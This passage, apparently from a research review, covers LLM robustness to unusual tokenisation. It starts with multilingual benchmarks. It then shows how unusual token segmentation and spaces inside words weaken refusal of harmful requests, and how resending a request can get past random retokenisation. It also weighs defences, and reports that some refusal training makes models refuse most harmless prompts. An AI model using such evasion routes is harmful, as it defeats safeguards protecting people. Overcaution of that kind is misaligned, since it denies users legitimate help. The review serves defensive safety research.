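| MLQA (reading) | 24.4 | 41.4 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.7 | 15.7 |
| Global-MMLU-Lite (knowledge) | 20.4 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 9.8 | 18.7 |
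| Multi-ARC (science) | 24.3 | 41.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 26.7 |
| Multi-HellaSwag (continuations) | 25.8 | 43.8 | 12.2 | 21.1 | 10.0 | 27.3 |
| Belebele (reading) | 20.2 | 35.6 | 6.7 | 10.4 | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| Average | 23.8 | 41.0 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 9.9 | 20.9 |

Llama loses the most on every task. Gemma loses the least on average with random segmentations, and Qwen loses the least with single characters. Models tended to lose more on the first two tasks, which ask for short written answers, than on multiple choice when the segmentation was random. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite in English and suggested that models recover as they write because their own output is canonically segmented. The multilingual results give that idea little support.

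Larger models again did better. From Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-14B, the loss with random segmentations fell from 21.1% to 16.2% in mathematics and from 14.6% to 10.8% in reading.

English was among the most stable languages when Ghosh and Jyothi split text into smaller tokens, and Qwen kept nearly all of its English accuracy even when the tokens were close to single characters. Qwen's accuracy fell further in Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma's fell severely in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama's accuracy fell a lot even in German, French and Portuguese. Ghosh and Jyothi link robustness to how much of a language the training data contained, but Dutch and Swedish are common online, so the amount of data is unlikely to be the whole reason.

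They also conclude that languages whose words the tokeniser splits into more pieces are less robust. Their statistical test does not quite show this, because it compares questions within a single language rather than comparing languages with each other. In English, one more token per word in the canonical segmentation was associated with about two-thirds lower odds of a correct answer after the text was resegmented, controlling for whether the model had answered correctly before. In Italian and Basque, the odds were only about 13% lower.

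#### Length and changed boundaries

Resegmented prompts usually contain more tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with segmentations that had at most 5% more tokens than the canonical one. The table shows accuracy for some of the 24 languages in this comparison. The average score with canonical segmentation matches Qwen3-8B's in the main results.

| Language | Canonical | Recut, similar length | Loss in points |
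|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% | 7.8 |
| Nepali | 57.6% | 50.8% | 6.8 |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | 5.3 |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% | 4.5 |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% | 1.5 |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | 0.2 |
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% | 0.1 |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% | −0.4 |

Ghosh and Jyothi write that the loss largely persists when the random segmentation is about as long as the canonical one. Over all 24 languages, though, the average loss is then 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for Qwen with unrestricted random segmentations. In languages such as Hungarian, changed boundaries clearly reduce performance by themselves. The additional loss with unrestricted segmentations may come from length or from the larger number of changed tokens, since a segmentation of nearly canonical length usually keeps most of the canonical tokens.

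#### Few segmentations to choose from

The main analysis leaves out nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Gujarati, because Qwen's tokeniser already splits their text almost into single characters. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 segmentations with Qwen's vocabulary and about 10^60 with Gemma's. On Gujarati science questions, random segmentation lowered Qwen's accuracy from 54.3% to 52.6% and Gemma's from 60.8% to 56.6%. Qwen's smaller drop is weak evidence that it is robust, because its random segmentation of a Gujarati prompt is nearly the same as the original.

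#### Matching translations

Ghosh and Jyothi also used the models' internal states to match sentences with their translations. Splitting the sentences into different tokens made the matches less accurate in all three models. Thai was the most sensitive language, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were comparatively robust.

#### Fine-tuning on several segmentations

Finally, they fine-tuned Qwen on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all the languages. They trained one version on 30 copies of each question with the canonical segmentation, and another on 30 copies with varied segmentations, chosen to range in length from the canonical segmentation to single characters.

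| Training | Canonical | Random | Characters | Relative loss, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% | 8.6% |

Training on varied copies gave the best accuracy in every column, and the benefit carried over from English to other languages. But canonical copies gave most of the same gain, and the relative loss after training on varied copies was no smaller than before any fine-tuning. Variety mainly prevented the small decline in robustness that came with canonical copies, although Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective remedy for sensitivity to tokenisation.

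### Why models look robust in one study and brittle in another

The results of Zheng and colleagues overlap with those of Steger and colleagues, although one paper describes them as robustness and the other as brittleness. Steger and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on canonical tokenisation lost 29.8 points but kept 68% of its score. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, OLMo-2-7B kept 73% of its score on average, and its 37-point loss on ARC-E was larger than the Llama model's loss.

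Model size accounts for part of the remaining difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost more than ten times as many points as Qwen2.5-7B on the same character-level questions, so we should expect a one-billion-parameter model to do badly. Random segmentation also lowers scores more on the letter questions that Steger and colleagues used than on general ones. The slight decline after training on canonical copies suggests that narrow canonical fine-tuning may add to the loss. Separating its effect from that of size would require testing the small Llama model on ordinary questions before and after the fine-tuning.

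The set of segmentations used has a smaller effect. Zheng and colleagues only split canonical tokens, whereas Steger and colleagues measured the 29.8-point loss on segmentations that can also move canonical boundaries. They tried both kinds on their eight-billion-parameter model. Across six general tests, splitting tokens with StochasTok lowered the score by 3.6 points on average, and drawing uniformly from all segmentations lowered it by 5.6. On the letter questions, the losses were 11.5 and 13.6 points.

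How a test is run can matter more. Both teams tested an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on five of the same benchmarks and measured the following losses in points.

| Test | Zheng and colleagues | Steger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| COPA | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| CSQA | 11.4 | 5.3 |
| HellaSwag | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| PIQA | 12.6 | 1.9 |

Steger and colleagues drew from a wider set of segmentations than Zheng and colleagues, yet found less than half the average loss. They scored the model by which option it assigned the highest probability, whereas Zheng and colleagues required it to write its choice. Non-canonical segmentation of the prompt may disturb the writing of an answer more than the ranking of the options. Steger and colleagues also put ten canonically tokenised solved examples before each question, which may have made the task clearer.

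Random segmentation in training would therefore help a large instruction-tuned English model little on average. Small models and models for many other languages could gain more. Frontier models are much larger than any tested here and may lose even less performance on unfamiliar segmentations, but outsiders cannot check this through a service that accepts only text.

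## Refusal under changed segmentation, and random retokenisation as a defence

When a harmful request is split into tokens in an unusual way, whether a model refuses it depends on its refusal training as well as its ability to understand the text, and that training may not carry over.

### Understanding a request and refusing it

When a model receives a harmful request in an unusual segmentation, there are four possible outcomes.

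| | Refuses | Does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the request | Declines because the request is harmful | Gives harmful help |
| Does not understand it | Declines because the text looks odd | Gives a confused or irrelevant answer |

The person asking gets what they wanted only if the model gives harmful help. But a model that fails to understand the request is safe by accident, and may lose that protection when its developer improves its ability to read such text. A model that declines because the text looks odd will also turn away harmless requests from people who type badly. Counting refusals of harmful requests cannot distinguish these cases, so a test also needs harmless requests in the same segmentations and a judge to read the answers that are not refusals.

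Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that open models are less likely to refuse a harmful request under some segmentations, even when its text is unchanged. They attribute this to safety training using far less data than pretraining. A model sees enough text in pretraining to learn something about the meaning of many segmentations, but what it later learns about refusing may apply mainly to the canonical segmentation.

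Measurements by Li, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*, support the idea that refusal comes from the later stage. For the first word of a model's answer, they subtracted the highest score the model gave to a complying word, such as "Sure", from the highest score it gave to a refusing word, such as "Sorry". The scores are logarithmic, so a difference of 9 makes the refusing word about 8,000 times as probable. On 50 harmful requests, the average difference was between 1.6 and 2.6 in three base models and between 9.0 and 15.7 in their instruction-tuned versions. In all five instruction-tuned models they examined, most of the difference arose in roughly the last 30% of the layers. Models reassemble split words much earlier, so a model could identify a word correctly and still fail to refuse.

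Li and colleagues then added spaces inside words in the requests. In each of the five models, this could make the difference negative for at least 80% of the requests that the model had been inclined to refuse. The models could still identify some of the broken-up words. When asked what 20 such words referred to, they got between 30% and 60% right. The test had no comparison with intact words, so it doesn't show how much understanding was lost.

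A complying first word did not always lead to harmful help. Of 167 answers to requests for which the difference had become negative, a judge model rated 30 as harmful, 50 as partly harmful and 87 as not harmful. The first word is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not reliably show whether the full answer is harmful.

### What the training data lack

Li and colleagues also searched 30,000 examples from three public alignment datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and BeaverTails) for requests deliberately altered with added spaces, swapped letters or mixed capitals, and found none. Their detector caught at least 99% of artificial examples with swapped letters or mixed capitals, and every example with ten or more added spaces. It caught only 30% of those with three added spaces, so the datasets may contain a few lightly altered requests. Companies keep most of their safety data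 private, and these datasets are only a rough guide to it.

The gap is even wider for segmentation, because these datasets store text, which the tokeniser converts to canonical tokens when training begins. No matter how varied the requests are, a model never learns to refuse one in a non-canonical segmentation unless its developer also randomises the tokeniser.

### BPE-dropout on incoming prompts

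Random segmentation was first used in this field as a defence. In 2023, researchers showed that a computer search could find strings of apparently meaningless text that made chat models comply with harmful requests when added to them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, reasoned that such a string probably depends on an exact combination of tokens. Splitting the tokens differently might therefore disable it, while an ordinary request would remain readable because training data contains many misspelled and broken-up words.

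They applied BPE-dropout to prompts for Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Falcon-7B-Instruct, with p = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and averaged four runs. A rate of 0.4 worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests at that rate, with and without the added string.

| Model | With string: canonical | With string: p = 0.4 | Plain request: canonical | Plain request: p = 0.4 |
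|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

The defence weakened the attack on Vicuna and Guanaco, but both still complied about half the time. It did nothing useful for Falcon, which complied with most harmful requests even without the attack string, so the defence had little refusal to restore.

Refusal of plain harmful requests became slightly worse on Vicuna and barely changed on Guanaco. Jain and colleagues drew the broader conclusion that models are not good at refusing when the usual tokenisation is disrupted, and reported that Guanaco complied about equally often with and without the adversarial string. The figures at p = 0.4 support the broader conclusion only weakly. Vicuna's failures nearly doubled, from 6% to 11%, but that is a difference of five requests in a hundred.

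Vicuna's response to one request changed with the dropout rate. It complied when the request and its string were in their canonical segmentation. At p = 0.4 it refused, and at p = 0.8 it replied that it was not sure what the user was asking. Neither rate produced the harmful answer, but at p = 0.8 this was because dropout had made the request unintelligible to the model.

The defence also made ordinary answers worse. On AlpacaEval, a test that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, Vicuna's win rate fell from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. Retokenised prompts also contain more tokens, so they take up more of a model's context window.

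Jain and colleagues also tested paraphrasing, in which a second model rewrites the prompt before the first one answers. This protected much better, reducing compliance from 79% to 5% on Vicuna and from 96% to 33% on Guanaco, about the level for plain requests. AlpacaEval scores fell by about 10% on average, and by more on Guanaco. More recent results suggest a greater loss of usefulness. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, paraphrasing raised the share of harmless prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused from 8.0% to 33.2%. These prompts came from XSTest and resemble harmful ones, so the share would probably be lower in ordinary use.

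A defence also has to withstand attackers who know about it. Jain and colleagues tried one attack designed with retokenisation in mind, and against this defence it did no better on Vicuna or Guanaco than the original attack. However, they had prepared it without BPE-dropout switched on, so the result is weak evidence of how the defence would fare against an attacker who optimises against it directly.

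### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Later papers mostly use retokenisation as a baseline for newer methods. *LightDefense* (Yang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tests it on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-chat against five published attacks, all of which change or add to the wording of a request. *CCFC* (2025) covers four of these attacks, as well as plain harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The table shows the share of attempts counted as successful, so lower is better.

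| Test | Vicuna: no defence | Vicuna: retokenised | Llama 2: no defence | Llama 2: retokenised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests (AdvBench) | 8% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 100% | 42% | 32% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 76% | 2% | 10% |
| PAIR | 88% | 76% | 18% | 20% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 10% | 40% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 72% | 0% | 5% |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 92% | 70% | 12% | 36% |

Retokenisation works best against GCG, the kind of attack that Jain and colleagues had in mind. The other attacks rely more on the meaning of the text, which retokenisation doesn't change. On Vicuna, the defence helps only a little against them. On Llama 2, which refuses much more reliably without the defence, it raises the attack success rate in every test except GCG and AdvBench.

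Some of that increase comes from how success is counted. In the DeepInception test on Llama 2, the success rate rose from 10% to 40%, but the average harmfulness of the answers fell from 1.18 to 1.16, on a scale where 1 is harmless. If the scores are whole numbers, at most 16% of the answers scored above 1, so at least 24 of the 40 percentage points were answers that the same evaluation rated harmless, as one would expect from a model that had neither understood nor refused. Yang and colleagues give no harmfulness score for XSTest, where the increase from 12% to 36% may reflect confusion, real compliance or both.

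The table contains less independent evidence than it appears to. *CCFC* gives the same success rates as *LightDefense* for the four attacks they share, so the two papers probably took them from one source. The results for plain requests are also hard to reconcile. Undefended Vicuna complied with 8% of AdvBench requests but 92% of unsafe XSTest prompts, which suggests that the two tests measured success differently.

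In the tests by Yang and colleagues, retokenisation made the models refuse only slightly more harmless prompts. Vicuna answered 95.8% of them, down from 97.8%, and Llama 2 answered 96.9%, down from 98.7%. The fall in AlpacaEval scores suggests that the answers themselves get worse.

The wording of refusals also changes. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, recorded the opening words of Llama 2's replies to 50 harmful requests. When the requests contained no attack and no defence was used, 96% of its refusals began "I cannot fulfill" and 4% "I apologize". When the requests contained an attack and were retokenised, 26% of replies began "I cannot fulfill", 70% "I apologize" and 4% "I'm". Gu and colleagues take the similar openings as evidence that retokenisation activates the refusals the model learned in training. But an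 apology can also introduce a reply that the request makes no sense, as it did for Vicuna at p = 0.8, and a test that recognises refusals by their first words would count that reply as a refusal too.

Vicuna and Llama 2 date from 2023. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) tested five defences, including retokenisation, on somewhat newer models with up to five billion parameters. The protection from prompt-level defences varied with both the model and the attack.

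#### The luck of the draw

Averages over random draws also hide how much a model's response to a single request can vary. Li and colleagues examined this with SmoothLLM, a related defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. They made ten copies of each of 50 prompts, with 10% of the characters changed. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the copies fell into two groups, with an average difference between the refusing and complying scores of 8.9 in one and −0.5 in the other, although all copies of a prompt had the same meaning. Qwen refused a majority of the copies for 50% of the prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B did so for 88%. SmoothLLM changes the text as well as its tokens, but random retokenisation may cause similar variation.

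If a service draws a new segmentation for every message, a user can get more draws by resending the same request. If a model fails to refuse a request in 5% of draws, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent draws is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. An operator could reduce this risk by computing the random draw from the message text, so that the same message always receives the same segmentation.

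### Restoring the canonical segmentation

The opposite approach is to remove all variation in segmentation. A text-only service already does this, and a service that accepts tokens can do it by decoding them into text and encoding the text again. The model then receives the segmentation on which it learned to refuse, however the sender split the text.

Geh and colleagues write that this completely solves the problem only if tokens and strings correspond one to one, and that most tokenisers fail this condition. Gemma 2, for example, has two tokens for the letter "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 pairs of tokens that decode to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3. Most of these pairs are probably tokens that hold only part of a character, and so decode on their own to the same placeholder symbol. In Gemma 2, 129 such tokens would account for 8,256 of the pairs.

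The duplicates are a smaller problem than they appear from these numbers. Re-encoding can lose information, such as which of the two tokens for "q" the sender used, but it still keeps out unusual segmentations, because the model receives only what the tokeniser returns for the decoded text. The loss mainly affects legitimate users who need exact control of the tokens, for instance to fine-tune a model. No such check can protect a model with published weights, because whoever runs the model can omit the check.

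The operator also has to encode the whole conversation at once, because encoding its parts separately can leave a non-canonical boundary where they meet, as happens when a prompt ends inside a token. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing robustness, does this for the same reason, and checks that ordinary text could have produced the tokens in each test. With this and other corrections to tokenisation, attacks succeeded up to 28% more often on some models than in earlier implementations, with the same model weights and attack algorithms. Tokenisation mistakes in testing can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

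Restoring the canonical segmentation is a better defence than random retokenisation against requests whose segmentation has been changed. Both discard the sender's segmentation, but random retokenisation replaces it with another unusual one, on which the model may be less likely to refuse. Random retokenisation has an advantage only when an attacker has tuned the text to its canonical tokens, as in the attacks that Jain and colleagues studied.

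#### New tokens and added spaces

Neither approach undoes a change to the text. Re-encoding turns `lo|w` back into `low`, but it leaves "lo w" unchanged because those tokens are already canonical. To remove the space, the operator would have to work out what the user meant to type, which is much harder. Li and colleagues tried to reverse several kinds of alteration before the model received the text. This restored refusal in 60% to 100% of cases for swapped letters and altered capitals. For spaces inside words, it restored no refusals on four of the five models.

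A test of retokenisation has to pass the new token sequence directly to the model, because marking the new token boundaries with spaces in the prompt changes the text itself and may change the result.

### Counting characters per token

A third approach is to flag suspicious prompts and leave the rest unchanged. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) describes a filter that detects requests disguised with ciphers and other encodings by measuring the average number of characters per token. A BPE tokeniser has long tokens for common words but must split encoded text into short fragments. In one example, GPT-4o's tokeniser turned 613 characters of English into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher replaced each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, the same passage took 294 tokens, an average of 2.1.

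Zychlinski and Kainan collected about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways. For each of four tokenisers, they then chose the threshold that best separated ordinary from encoded prompts.

| Tokeniser | Threshold (characters per token) | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 2.69 | 99.8% | 0.994 |
| GPT-4o | 2.92 | 99.8% | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.71 | 99.9% | 0.997 |
| Gemma 3 | 2.81 | 99.7% | 0.991 |

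The F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's prompts that the filter finds with the share of prompts it assigns to the class that belong there. A perfect score is 1.

The results for single encodings allow an estimate of the false alarm rate. With Qwen 3's tokeniser, accuracy was 99.6% for four of the five encodings, each tested against the same ordinary prompts. The four results were probably identical because nearly all the errors were ordinary prompts below the threshold. That would be about 160 prompts, a false alarm rate of 0.8%. The same calculation gives 0.8% for GPT-4o, 0.4% for Llama 3.2 and 1.2% for Gemma 3. By comparison, the filters that Jain and colleagues built in 2023 to detect improbable text flagged 6% to 9% of ordinary prompts on average, although they were designed for a different kind of attack.

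A real service would probably see higher rates than these, because Zychlinski and Kainan chose the thresholds on the same prompts they used for testing, and all of those were in English. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text has few characters per token, as encoded text does, so the filter cannot reliably tell the two apart. They therefore recognise such languages with GPT-2's tokeniser, which often needs several tokens for a single character, and treat them separately. They did not test encoded text in those languages.

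A short encoded passage inside a long ordinary prompt barely changes the average. To find such passages, Zychlinski and Kainan apply the threshold to a moving window of five tokens. This probably causes more false alarms, because unusual names, chemical terms and web addresses also consist of short tokens.

The filter is poorly suited to detecting non-canonical segmentations, and Zychlinski and Kainan did not test it on any. The English passage in their example would need 210 tokens, 64% more than its canonical 128, to fall below the GPT-4o threshold. Steger and colleagues found that BPE-dropout at p = 0.25 raised a phrase's token count by only about 16%, so text recut at that rate would normally pass. A service that receives tokens can detect every non-canonical sequence by decoding and re-encoding it, without a threshold. The filter is more useful for altered text, which re-encoding does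 not change. An operator who combines the filter with random retokenisation should run the filter first, since retokenisation shortens the tokens in every prompt.

### Training refusal on altered text

The defences described so far leave the model unchanged. The alternative is to train it on the kinds of input missing from its safety data. Li and colleagues tried this by randomly changing the spacing, spelling and capitals in half of the harmful requests in their training data. They paired every harmful request, altered or not, with a refusal. They compared SFT, which here trains a model to reproduce the refusal, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it to prefer the refusal to a harmful answer.

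The harmful columns in the table show the share of 200 requests for which at least one altered version got a harmful answer. The harmless columns show the share of 250 harmless prompts, with unaltered text, that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: SFT | Harmful: DPO | Harmless: before | Harmless: SFT | Harmless: DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 6.0% | 35.5% | 7.2% | 66.8% | 7.2% |
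| Mistral-7B | 35.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% | 11.2% | 30.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0% | 8.5% | 11.0% | 4.4% | 32.4% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.5% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 14.0% | 1.5% | not compared | 6.0% | 66.8% | not compared |

SFT greatly reduced harmful answers on Llama and Gemma, but made both models refuse two-thirds of the harmless prompts. Li and colleagues count Mistral as a third success, although its rate of harmful answers fell by only 4.5 points and they say that differences below 10 points are within the disagreement between their judges. DPO caused no extra refusals but brought no reliable improvement. Its best result, on Mistral, did not replicate well when Li and colleagues repeated the training four times on a smaller dataset, with rates of harmful answers ranging from 20% to 37%.

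The altered text is probably not the main reason for the excessive refusals. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on refusals of unaltered requests, without any helpful examples, and it refused 56.4% of the harmless prompts. Jain and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that a model trained only to refuse harmful requests soon refuses everything.

Two methods that don't retrain the model did better on altered text. Llama-Guard-3, a separate model that screens prompts for harmful content, reduced harmful answers from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral, and raised refusals of harmless prompts by only 0.8 points on each. Letting Qwen3-4B write out its reasoning before answering reduced harmful answers from 5.5% to 1.5%. In the examples Li and colleagues print, the model first spells out the broken words correctly, then identifies the request as harmful. Reasoning may help with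 recut text for the same reason, but they did not test that.

### The missing experiment

Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that BPE-dropout during fine-tuning might produce models that also refuse retokenised requests. No published study seems to have tried it. The nearest evidence comes from question answering, where fine-tuning on random segmentations made a small model far more accurate when tested on segmentations chosen to cause errors. That is encouraging, but refusal might not improve in the same way. If the training improves a model's understanding of retokenised requests more than its tendency to refuse them, the model could give harmful answers where it previously gave confused ones.

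A suitable experiment would start from several open models and one set of training data, with refusals for harmful requests and helpful answers for harmless ones. The harmless requests should include some that resemble harmful ones. The researchers would train four versions of each model:

- one with canonical segmentations throughout
- one with random segmentations of the harmful requests only
- one with random segmentations of the harmless requests only
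- one with random segmentations of both

Ghosh and Jyothi found that repeating a question in its canonical form produced most of the gain they measured from varied segmentations, so all versions should receive the same number of copies of each request.

The version with only the harmful requests retokenised tests whether the model learns to treat odd tokens as a reason to refuse. If it does, it would also refuse harmless requests that have been retokenised. The version with only the harmless requests retokenised shows the effect of adopting random segmentation to improve general ability while leaving the safety data unchanged. If this version complies with more harmful requests than the canonical version does, random fine-tuning makes the model less safe in a way that accuracy tests would not detect.

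Each version would then answer new harmful and harmless requests tokenised in the canonical way, with BPE-dropout at several rates, and with uniform sampling, which produces segmentations that are rare or absent in training. Judges would sort the answers into refusals, relevant answers and confused ones. A separate test on misspelled requests would show whether the training also helps with altered text. To test the worst case, the researchers could search for segmentations that weaken refusal and publish only the overall rates.

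The sample would have to be larger than in most of the studies above. With 200 requests per version, refusal rates of 95% and 90% differ by less than two standard errors, so a real loss of five points could easily be mistaken for chance. It would also help to train each version several times, because repeated runs on Mistral varied over a 17-point range, and to have people check a sample of the ratings, because the judges sometimes disagreed.
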